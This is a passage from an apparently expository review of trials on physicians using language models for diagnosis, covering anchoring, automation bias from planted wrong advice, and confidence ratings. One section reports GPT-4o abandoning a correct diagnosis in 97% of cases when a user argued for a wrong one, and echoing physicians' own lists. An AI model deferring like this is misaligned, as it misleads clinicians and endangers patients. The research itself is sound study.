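Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to one's first idea. To separate it from poor prompting, researchers need to record the physician's first answer and make sure the AI has the full case. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) did both in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. Twenty internists worked on 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them as diagnostic puzzles. For each case, two physicians first listed up to ten possible diagnoses without help. When they then revised their lists, both could use search engines and other references, but only one could use AMIE, a Google language model trained for medical reasoning. AMIE's chat window already contained the case text and suggested an opening question asking for the ten most likely diagnoses.

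| | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | Right diagnosis listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Physicians with search | 44.4% | 24.3% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

AMIE clearly helped physicians, who after using it added the right diagnosis to 73 lists that had lacked it and dropped it from only 11. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the GPT-4 trial as the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but McDuff and colleagues also randomly assigned physicians to AI or search, and those given AI did better.

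Physicians with AMIE closed about half of the gap between physicians with search and AMIE alone. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians with GPT-4 closed about an eighth of the equivalent gap (2 of 16 points). This difference is consistent with many of them never getting GPT-4 to produce its best answer, although the two studies used different cases, models and scoring. The remaining half of the gap in the AMIE study is harder to explain by poor prompting, because AMIE had the text of the case and the physicians had a good question ready to send.

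McDuff and colleagues report that physicians tended to anchor on their first list, and that having to write one may have made this worse. The results for the diagnosis listed first are consistent with anchoring. AMIE helped physicians put the right disease somewhere on the list, but it was little better than search at helping them put it at the top. Physicians can add a suggestion to a list and keep their own first choice, but moving the suggestion to the top means demoting that choice. This is only weak evidence, because AMIE alone was just 5 points ahead of physicians with search on that measure, so they had little to gain.

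### Physicians who changed their answers

Physicians do not seem to dismiss AI advice routinely. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain after a walk. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after consulting GPT-4. They all saw the same prepared GPT-4 reply for two questions and chatted with GPT-4 themselves for the other two.

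Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Much of the gain came from the first question, on what to do with the patient. Only 12% initially gave the right answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Most preferred a daily baby aspirin and a stress test within two or three days. Goh and colleagues conclude that physicians are willing to change their minds and do not simply anchor on their first decision.

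The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone. GPT-4 also had the advantage of a written summary that described a subtle abnormality in the patient's heart tracing. The physicians had to spot it themselves, though Goh and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. Willingness to switch is also only good if the advice is right, and when the researchers repeated the same prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended the stress test.

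Even so, these physicians often took advice when it was on the screen and answered their question, so blanket distrust of AI is unlikely to explain the result of the diagnosis trial. Anchoring is still possible in harder cases, where a physician who changes their mind has to abandon an argument they have built for one disease rather than just a multiple-choice answer.

### Marks for writing more

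Some of GPT-4's lead in the diagnosis trial may have come from the scoring. A language model can fill every box of a grid in seconds. The physicians spent about nine minutes on each case and were paid the same whatever they scored, unlike the BCG consultants, whose performance counted towards a bonus. A physician who recognized the disease but wrote only two words of evidence would score lower than GPT-4 even if their diagnosis was just as good. A physician who took the right final diagnosis from GPT-4 and ignored the rest of its answer would gain only a few points. The 16-point gap is a difference in marks, so it does not mean that GPT-4 would correctly diagnose 16 more patients in every hundred.

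A trial by many of the same researchers, in which GPT-4 did help, provides better evidence on scoring. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 physicians on management, or deciding what to do for a patient, which often has no single right answer. If a scan happens to reveal a 2-centimeter lung nodule, for instance, an immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans may suit one who does not have long to live.

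The physicians, half of whom had GPT-4, worked on up to five vignettes in an hour. They received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers. A panel of experts wrote a scoring guide for each case that gave points for any answer they considered reasonable. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. The scores look low because the guides listed many more good answers than one person would give. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, so there was no sign that physicians failed to make use of its help, although the interval for that comparison runs from 9 points behind GPT-4 to 7 points ahead.

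The preprint *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that the GPT-4 group might have scored higher simply by writing more. The journal version adjusted for answer length, which cut the advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.7. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and adjusting for time left an advantage of 5.4 points. The length adjustment may go too far, since answers with more good ideas are usually longer. But it shows how much verbosity could matter in the diagnosis trial, where most of the marks were also for written detail.

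The management trial could easily have missed overreliance because its scoring did not penalize wrong answers. A physician who copied five of GPT-4's suggestions, two of them bad, would have earned points for the other three. As a partial check, one of the researchers rated every response for potential harm without knowing who had written it. He judged that 7.7% of responses from the GPT-4 group could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% from the other group.

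### Whether the two trials disagree

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the diagnosis and management trials could have had different results because of the task, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the chatbot. The difference could also be due to chance. The interval in the diagnosis trial runs from −4 to 8 points, which includes the 6.5-point difference in the management trial. GPT-4 may have helped by a similar amount in both, with only the management trial large enough to detect it. The two trials therefore don't establish that GPT-4 helps physicians with treatment but not with diagnosis.

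The trials differ more in how far physicians with GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone, which was about 16 points for diagnosis and 1 point for management. If that difference is real, it may be because management questions seldom require physicians to choose between their own answer and GPT-4's. They can add GPT-4's suggestion to their plan without dropping anything, much as the physicians in McDuff and colleagues' study could lengthen their lists.

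The physicians in Siden and colleagues' interviews generally disliked what GPT-4 wrote about a management case. They found it too broad and lacking in details specific to the patient and the setting, and they reported relying more on their own experience. In some management cases in the chat logs, physicians with access to GPT-4 did not use it at all. Yet management is where the trials found a clear benefit, so physicians' opinion of the advice was a poor guide to whether it would help them.

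### Failing to ask and failing to accept

A larger experiment with members of the public shows how much help was lost at each step, which the physician trials do not. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. Participants had to choose a level of care, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different language model. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

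Physicians who did not know the intended answers had listed relevant conditions for each scenario. Bean and colleagues counted how often at least one of these conditions appeared in the model's response to the whole scenario, in a participant's chat with the model, and in the participant's final answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
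| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second is a failure to elicit. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when used alone, but in about 69% of conversations with participants. The larger drop, from the second row to the third, is a failure to accept. Participants ended up with a relevant condition at most half as often as the models had mentioned one. The 95% may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because one match counted as correct and a longer list has more chances of a match. This objection applies less to the second drop, though participants also gave shorter lists than the models had.

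Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant supplied more later in only 7 of those. Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which left little room for another answer. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would normally ask for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

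Most of these participants probably lacked discrimination, the ability to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than being stubborn, as "failure to accept" may suggest. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so picking from the models' suggestions at random would have done almost as well. Urging participants to trust the model more would have led them to accept more of its wrong suggestions too.

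The control group also had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model, so some of those participants would have done better with a search engine. The groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care, with 43% of answers correct overall, compared with 56% for the models alone. Participants therefore both missed good advice from the model and relied on it when another source would have served them better.

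These figures give a rough idea of what a remedy could achieve. If conversations had contained a relevant condition as often as the models produced one alone, and participants had kept these conditions at the same rate as before, fewer than half of the final answers would have included one. If participants had instead kept every relevant condition the models did mention, about 69% would have. Both steps should be easier for physicians, who know which findings to report and can judge a suggested diagnosis against their training. But the physicians in McDuff and colleagues' study still fell short of AMIE when it had the text of the case, so giving a chatbot the patient's full record would probably not be enough for them either.

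## The same medical cases with a redesigned way of consulting the AI

If physicians gained little from GPT-4 because they asked it too little or ignored its answers, changing how they consult it should help. About a year after the diagnosis trial, several of the same researchers tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). They gave 70 physicians the same six vignettes and marked their answers with the same 19-point scheme. Using GPT-4 with a special set of instructions, the physicians scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than without AI.

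Everett and colleagues wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message, without retraining the model. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's, and criticize both. The comparison was a table listing each candidate diagnosis, whether it came from the physician, GPT-4 or both, and brief evidence for and against it. To broaden the physicians' thinking, GPT-4 offered five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, although the physicians had to write only three of each.

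### Two orders of consultation

In the AI-first workflow, the physician first pasted the whole vignette into the chat, and GPT-4 replied with its diagnoses and next steps. The physician could then question it and ask for the comparison table before submitting an answer.

In the AI-second workflow, the physician first answered without AI, using their usual references. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the chat. GPT-4 produced what was meant to be an independent analysis, followed immediately by the comparison table. After any further discussion, the physician revised or kept their original answers.

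The 39 residents and 31 attendings nearly all practised internal medicine. They joined one-hour online sessions in groups of up to five, and the researchers randomly assigned each session to one workflow. The AI-first group had 27 physicians, who completed 108 cases, and the AI-second group had 43, who completed 146. A facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the vignette. The researchers reminded them that GPT-4 could be wrong and encouraged them to challenge it.

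| | Mean score | Gain over conventional resources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% or 90% | |

The article gives three scores for GPT-4 alone: 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 90% is probably the median rounded up, and the 87% is probably the mean. If so, 87% is the right figure to compare with the physicians' mean scores. All three figures are based on 30 graded answers, five for each vignette.

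The trial does not show which order is better overall. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher (interval −1.7 to 7.6), but Everett and colleagues had recruited too few physicians to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 10 points. The AI-first group also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the interval alone suggests.

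### Which answers changed

Physicians in the AI-second group answered twice, so the researchers could see how each answer changed, which was impossible in the 2024 trial. The final diagnosis and next steps together were worth 4 of the 19 points. By the article's count, the score on these parts rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83, though these add up to 147, one more than the number of cases. The score rose from zero to full marks in eight cases and fell by more than one point in only one.

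Many of the cases with unchanged scores had no room to improve. Physicians already had full marks on these parts in 61 cases before they consulted GPT-4. Scores rose in about three in five of the roughly 85 cases that could have improved.

These changes also ease the worry that the 2024 trial's scoring rewarded GPT-4 for writing more. The diagnosis and next steps carried about a fifth of the marks but accounted for nearly half of the improvement, a net gain of about 0.6 points per case out of about 1.3. Extra detail should matter less in that part of the grid than in the lists of evidence.

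The counts can't be converted into RAIR and RSR because the article does not report whether GPT-4 was right in each case. In some of the 83 unchanged cases, the physician may have rejected a good suggestion. The 12 declines may reflect overreliance, or physicians may have abandoned a good answer on their own.

Physicians did not need to be good at prompting to use the system. A third of the AI-second group typed only the required vignette and answers, and everyone in that third still changed something after reading GPT-4's reply. Even a physician with no questions receives a full analysis, so this workflow largely removes the problem of failing to elicit useful information from the AI.

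### How the AI anchored on the physician

In the AI-second workflow, the system prompt told GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. But GPT-4 received those answers together with the vignette, so they could still influence its analysis.

Everett and colleagues checked a random sample of 29 cases from each group, drawn from two of the vignettes. In 48% of the AI-second cases, GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses. To see how often this would happen by coincidence, the researchers made the same comparison in the AI-first group, where GPT-4 had not seen the physician's answers, and found that all three diagnoses matched in only 3% of cases. Next steps overlapped completely in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases.

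Overlap does no harm if the physician's list is good. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, examined the effect of poor lists. They took 92 sets of physicians' answers from the trial and ran the cases through GPT-4o repeatedly, with and without those answers. In 25 of the sets, the physician had missed the correct diagnosis. For those cases, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis 96% of the time on its own, but only 61% of the time after seeing the physician's answers.

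Almost all of that loss came from one vignette, where the share fell from 90% to 2%. On another it fell from 100% to 78%, and on three others it stayed at 100%. No physician in this subset had worked on the sixth vignette. The effect of anchoring therefore seems to depend heavily on the case, and six vignettes are too few to say how often it would be serious.

Physicians most need a second opinion when they have missed the diagnosis, but RAIR leaves out cases in which anchoring on the physician's diagnosis turns the AI's right answer into a wrong one. A physician could accept every correct suggestion they saw, score a perfect RAIR, and still miss a diagnosis that GPT-4o would have given them if they had asked before sharing their own.

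Anchoring can also create false confirmation. A second opinion that agrees with the first adds evidence only if the two are at least partly independent. Nearly all participants in both groups said seeing GPT-4's recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. In the AI-second group, some of that confidence probably came from GPT-4 repeating their own list.

Newer models are less prone to this. Lopez and colleagues also tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. They gave each model some poor next steps and a physician's list of diagnoses from which they had removed the correct one. GPT-4o did worst. Its rate of including the correct diagnosis fell from 57% to 27%. The average drop was 5.4 percentage points, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

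A model that resists the physician is also harder to correct, though. In a further test, the researchers argued for a particular diagnosis after the model had chosen one. When GPT-4o was wrong and they argued for the right answer, it always switched. When it was right and they argued for a plausible wrong answer, it switched 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering switched about 27% of the time when wrong and 6% or 7% when right. GPT-4o behaved like the deferential user in the invented example, and these versions of GPT-5 like the sceptical one, except that here a human was advising the AI.

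For models that defer easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the AI's answer before giving one's own view. They also found that when physicians had already formed a view, saying that the physician was not confident in their reasoning removed the loss in GPT-5 without reducing the benefit when the physician's list was good.

Consulting the AI first might lead the physician to anchor on the AI instead. Everett and colleagues suspect that its suggestions are more persuasive before a physician has formed an opinion, but their trial did not measure this. A small comparison suggests the opposite. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, used 82 difficult endocrinology cases and PULSE, a system that combines a language model with searches of the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed each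 case before seeing PULSE's answer, while three other junior specialists and three residents saw it from the start.

The two groups reached similar accuracy, but the final results of the physicians who committed to a diagnosis first matched PULSE's more closely. Depending on the physician, only one of the two, physician or PULSE, was right in 6% to 15% of cases in that group, compared with 12% to 37% in the other. Answering first did not keep these physicians independent of the AI, though the groups were tiny and differed in experience.

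### Whether the design produced the gain

Everett and colleagues write that the gains are "attributable" to tailoring GPT-4 for collaboration and not to a better underlying model. In their preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, they wrote more cautiously of "potential gains" from tailoring.

There is good evidence that the gain did not come from a better model. If the model had improved enough to explain it, GPT-4's score when working alone should have risen, but its median was 92% in the 2024 trial and 89.5% in this one. Physicians using conventional resources scored almost the same in both trials, at 74% and 75%.

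Factors other than the design could also explain the results. Participants here had more experience with chatbots, with 31% using them less than once a month or never, compared with 58% in the 2024 trial. But experience is unlikely to explain everything, because the AI-first group had a larger share of these infrequent users than the AI-second group (41% against 26%) and scored at least as well. The facilitator's demonstration may also have helped, since nobody in the 2024 trial received training in prompting GPT-4.

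The baseline is another problem, because no group worked without AI throughout. The 75% for conventional resources comes from the first answers of the AI-second group. That group's gain of 6.8 points therefore includes whatever physicians would have gained just from looking at the case again.

This objection applies less to the AI-first result, which compares first attempts from two randomly assigned groups. But the other group's answers were drafts by people who knew that help was coming and may have tried less hard. This probably made little difference, because their score was very close to that of the 2024 control group.

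The trial also had no group using ordinary GPT-4, so the redesign has to be compared with the 2024 trial, where access to GPT-4 added 2 points. The AI-second gain was about 5 points larger than that, but a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of −2 to 11 for the difference. The AI-first gain was about 8 points larger, with a range of roughly 0 to 16. The redesign may well have worked better than ordinary GPT-4, but the two trials only just support that conclusion.

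GPT-4 with its default settings may also help when physicians consult it after answering on their own. In Goh and colleagues' chest-pain study, physicians' answers improved after they did this, but that study also lacked a group that reconsidered their answers without AI.

Even if the redesign produced the gain, the comparison and critique may not have caused it. The AI-first group did at least as well, although the comparison table was optional for them. In the AI-second group, GPT-4 failed to produce the table in 10% of cases, and the article does not report whether those physicians did worse.

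A simpler explanation is that physicians pasted in the whole case and a well-written prompt ensured a full, organized answer. This would fit the view that many physicians in 2024 never got GPT-4's best answer. Siden and colleagues' results suggest that pasting alone is not enough. A trial could settle this by giving one group ordinary GPT-4, another the prompt without the comparison, and a third the full system. Everett and colleagues elsewhere call their study exploratory and its results "hypothesis-generating", which is fairer than "attributable".

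### Cases where copying would have worked

Neither workflow beat GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign of complementarity. Huang and colleagues note that meta-analyses of people working with AI do not consistently find it either. Taking GPT-4's score as 87%, the AI-first group closed about 10 of the 12 points between unaided physicians and GPT-4, and the AI-second group closed about 7. Both groups did far better than the physicians in 2024, who closed an eighth of the gap. The remaining differences from GPT-4 were not statistically significant, but with only 30 GPT-4 answers, the trial could easily have missed a small difference.

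Physicians caught some of GPT-4's mistakes. One noticed that it had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. But catching mistakes could raise the scores only a little, because GPT-4's answers already earned most of the marks. A physician who copied its top three diagnoses, its evidence and its first three next steps would have scored about 87% on average, more than either group achieved.

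These vignettes were mostly within GPT-4's competence, so the trial tests underreliance much better than overreliance. A workflow that only made physicians more deferential to the AI would have raised their scores here, just as one that improved their judgment would have. To distinguish the two, researchers need cases in which the AI's advice is wrong.

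## Physicians given deliberately wrong AI advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Pakistan that gave 44 physicians six vignettes each. Half of the physicians could read GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. The physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026.

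### Three wrong recommendations out of six

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for the six vignettes and could also use conventional references. Consulting GPT-4o was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

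According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the researchers aimed for subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. If doctors could not have detected the errors, following them would not have been a failure of appropriate reliance.

| | Advice as written | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
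|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If the averages cover all six vignettes and the planted errors lowered scores only on the three flawed ones, the drop on those three was twice as large, about 28 points on the overall score and 37 on the top diagnosis. If the errors harmed only the 70% or so of physicians who consulted GPT-4o, their overall scores on the flawed vignettes fell by an average of around 40 points.

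The scoring put much more weight on the final answer than the 2024 GPT-4 trial did. MedPath lists 18 points for the best top diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable alternative, while everything else seems to add up to about 12, so a physician could gain little by writing more. But the plan registered before the trial began, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis only 2 points. A rough calculation suggests that the original weights would have produced an overall drop of 8 or 9 points instead of 14. The fall in top-diagnosis accuracy is the safer figure because both schemes give half marks for a reasonable alternative.

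### What planted errors can measure

The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without AI. The drop in scores may therefore be partly overreliance and partly the absence of the help that the other group received. On the flawed vignettes, the difference of about 28 points combines what right advice added to the scores physicians would have had without AI and what wrong advice took away from them. The trial cannot separate these two effects.

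This matters for deciding whether physicians should have the AI at all. If its advice is wrong in a share e of cases, the average effect of having it is

(1 − e) × G − e × L = G − e × (G + L)

If correct advice raises a physician's score by 20 points (G) and wrong advice lowers it by 8 (L), the AI helps on average as long as it is wrong in less than 71% of cases. If G is 5 and L is 23, that limit falls to 18%. The trial's results fit both examples, because G and L add up to 28 in each. When half of the advice is wrong, as it was for the second group, the AI raises the average score by 6 points in the first example and lowers it by 9 in the second. When only 5% is wrong, it raises the average in both, by about 19 points in the first and 4 in the second.

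*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial by the same group, did include physicians without AI, and it left GPT-4o's errors as they were. LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researchers work, reports that the 58 physicians averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. GPT-4o's advice clearly helped more than it harmed at its natural error rate on those cases. This result is compatible with the other trial, which measured the damage when GPT-4o's advice is wrong rather than the overall effect of having it.

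Wrong advice can also leave clinicians worse off than no advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy from baseline to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when explanations accompanied the biased predictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. L was therefore above zero in that experiment, but its size may differ for written advice on a vignette.

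The 28-point figure may overstate or understate the effect of mistakes an AI makes by itself. Real errors probably cluster in difficult cases, where the physician might have been wrong anyway, so following the AI would make less difference. The planted errors, by contrast, replaced correct advice. On the other hand, a physician who notices one error in a set of six may read the next recommendation more carefully. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes errors. Each real mistake might then be more likely to go unnoticed.

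Trials of this kind also provide little evidence about underreliance. The physicians did not record a diagnosis before they could see the advice, so neither RAIR nor RSR can be calculated. There is some sign of underreliance in the group with unaltered advice, who missed 9.5% of the marks for the top diagnosis although a correct recommendation was available for every case. Some of them never consulted the advice. But the researchers reported no score for physicians without AI on these vignettes, so it is unclear how much more the advice could have added.

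### Whether AI training protects

The 20-hour course did not prevent the harm, and the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained comparison group. Untrained physicians might have lost 50 points on the flawed vignettes, or 20 because they were less inclined to consult GPT-4o.

Training may do more to help people use an AI than to help them reject its wrong advice. The physicians who gained 28 points from GPT-4o in the other Pakistani trial had also received AI training, whereas those in the 2024 trial had none and gained only 2. The comparison is weak because the Pakistani physicians started from a much lower score and the vignettes were different. It does fit the results for the BCG consultants, where those given a prompting overview did better on the shoe task and, if anything, worse at choosing the brand.

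A general course can teach physicians that language models make convincing mistakes, but physicians still have to work out whether a particular recommendation is wrong. For a hard diagnosis, that can take as much medical knowledge as solving the case alone. A physician who responds to the course by doubting every recommendation will also reject good ones.

The problem may not be specific to AI either. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If people are generally bad at resisting a plausible wrong opinion, teaching them how language models work addresses only part of the problem.

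### A traffic light on each recommendation

The Lahore researchers next tried warning physicians about each case individually. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), they randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a rating. Each physician worked on six vignettes, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

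The physicians in the rating group saw two things when they opened a recommendation. At the top was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Next to the recommendation was a percentage and a red, orange or green light. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record of the same title explains how the researchers planned to produce the light. Three language models each state how confident they are in the recommendation, and the average determines the color:

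- red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy
- orange if it is at or above that accuracy but below 100%
- green only if it is 100%, which requires all three models to be completely confident

The three raters are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so the rating is probably better at catching planted errors than real ones. The model is more likely to approve its own mistakes than a recommendation that a researcher has altered.

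The invented ratings below show how much this could matter. ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 80%, and the two outside models are equally doubtful in both cases.

| | Planted error | ChatGPT's own error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 60% | 82% |
| Light | Red | Orange |

The rating fails more seriously when all three models share an error. Models from different companies learn from much of the same medical literature, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. A wrong recommendation could then get a high orange rating or even a green one, and the physician would have more reason to accept it than with no rating. The interface kept its standard safety warnings even on green, but those appear whether the advice is right or wrong. A trial that uses the models' natural errors would show how often wrong recommendations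 get high ratings.

A smaller problem with the thresholds is that benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right, while the ratings are the models' own stated confidence. Advice rated 90% is not necessarily right nine times out of ten. If the raters are generally overconfident, red will appear too rarely, and if they are too cautious, it will appear on a lot of good advice.

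It is unclear whether the ratings affected physicians' use of correct advice, because the abstract gives one difference for all six vignettes and several combinations of effects would produce it. The ratings may have added 15.2 points on the flawed vignettes and changed nothing on the sound ones. They may have added 20 points on the flawed vignettes and subtracted 4.8 on the sound ones, because physicians came to doubt good advice. Or they may have helped on both, if an orange or green light persuaded physicians to use a recommendation they would otherwise have ignored.

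These possibilities all come to 7.6 points in the trial, but they would differ much more in practice. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, the first combination would raise the average score by 0.8 points, and the second would lower it by 3.6. Physicians could also learn to ignore red lights if too many appeared on sound advice, as operators do with other false alarms. That risk is greater in live care, where some clinicians already see traffic-light alerts. The registered plan included a comparison of the effect across colors, which would help distinguish between these possibilities.

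Even with those gaps, this trial is better evidence for a safeguard than the 2025 trial was for training, because it directly compared physicians who saw the ratings with physicians who did not. It does not show which part of the safeguard worked, because the accuracy figure, the percentage and the light always appeared together. A reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes might have had some effect alone.

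### Learning from patients' outcomes

Neither Lahore trial told physicians how their patients fared. In a clinic, that feedback might eventually reveal that an AI is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn from it. The 223 participants included in the analysis were recruited through an online survey platform, said they worked as doctors, and passed the attention checks. Each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

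The classification was meaningless. In one experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both categories recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In another, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each category from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

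| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the AI's advice on the effective drug meant withholding a treatment that worked. At these treatment rates, the label alone would lead to about 17 fewer recoveries per hundred patients in the "lowly sensitive" category than in the other. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow it significantly more closely, so asking physicians how much they trusted it would not have identified those most likely to follow its wrong advice.

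Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from the evidence, but the evidence on the effective drug was quite limited. The average participant treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "lowly sensitive" ones. Even if exactly 70% of each group had recovered, samples this small could not rule out a true difference of up to about 28 points between the categories. The participants' ratings differed by 18.5 points, which is within that range. A participant who started with reason to trust the classification could have watched the outcomes carefully and still believed it.

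Participants' ratings of the useless drug are harder to excuse. They treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, enough to rule out an effect anywhere near as large as their ratings implied. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality. People see many treated patients recover and credit the treatment, without giving enough weight to untreated patients who also recover. Some participants may have thought the question was about how often treated patients recovered, though. In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered.

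It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI, because no group worked without the labels. In an earlier study by the same researchers, anonymous internet users made similar mistakes with the same kind of classification, although the instructions had not emphasized AI. As with the wrong advice attributed to a human expert, the source may matter less than being told what to expect.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The disease was invented, so participants had no medical knowledge to check the classification against, and nothing in the instructions suggested that it was experimental. Physicians also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. They argue that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries participants had just seen. This is convincing for the useless drug. For the effective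 one, testing the AI would have meant treating more of the patients it advised against treating. In a real clinic, that means overriding the advice before there is any evidence that it is wrong.

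## Dermatologists shown AI answers with citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both how often physicians adopted right advice and how often the same physicians resisted wrong advice. None of the other medical trials so far reported both. The 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose overall, but physicians usually gave up a right answer when the AI's answer was wrong and one of its sources seemed to support it.

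### An answer and its sources

The AI was CORA, a system built around Meta's language model Llama 4 Scout. For each question, software retrieved relevant passages from a library of 72 European clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook and gave them to the model. The model answered from those passages and cited the ones it used.

The physicians worked in 21 countries, and all but three had finished their residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's choice and up to five cited passages, and marked whether each passage supported that choice. They then kept or changed their own answer. CORA gave no reasons for its choice other than the passages.

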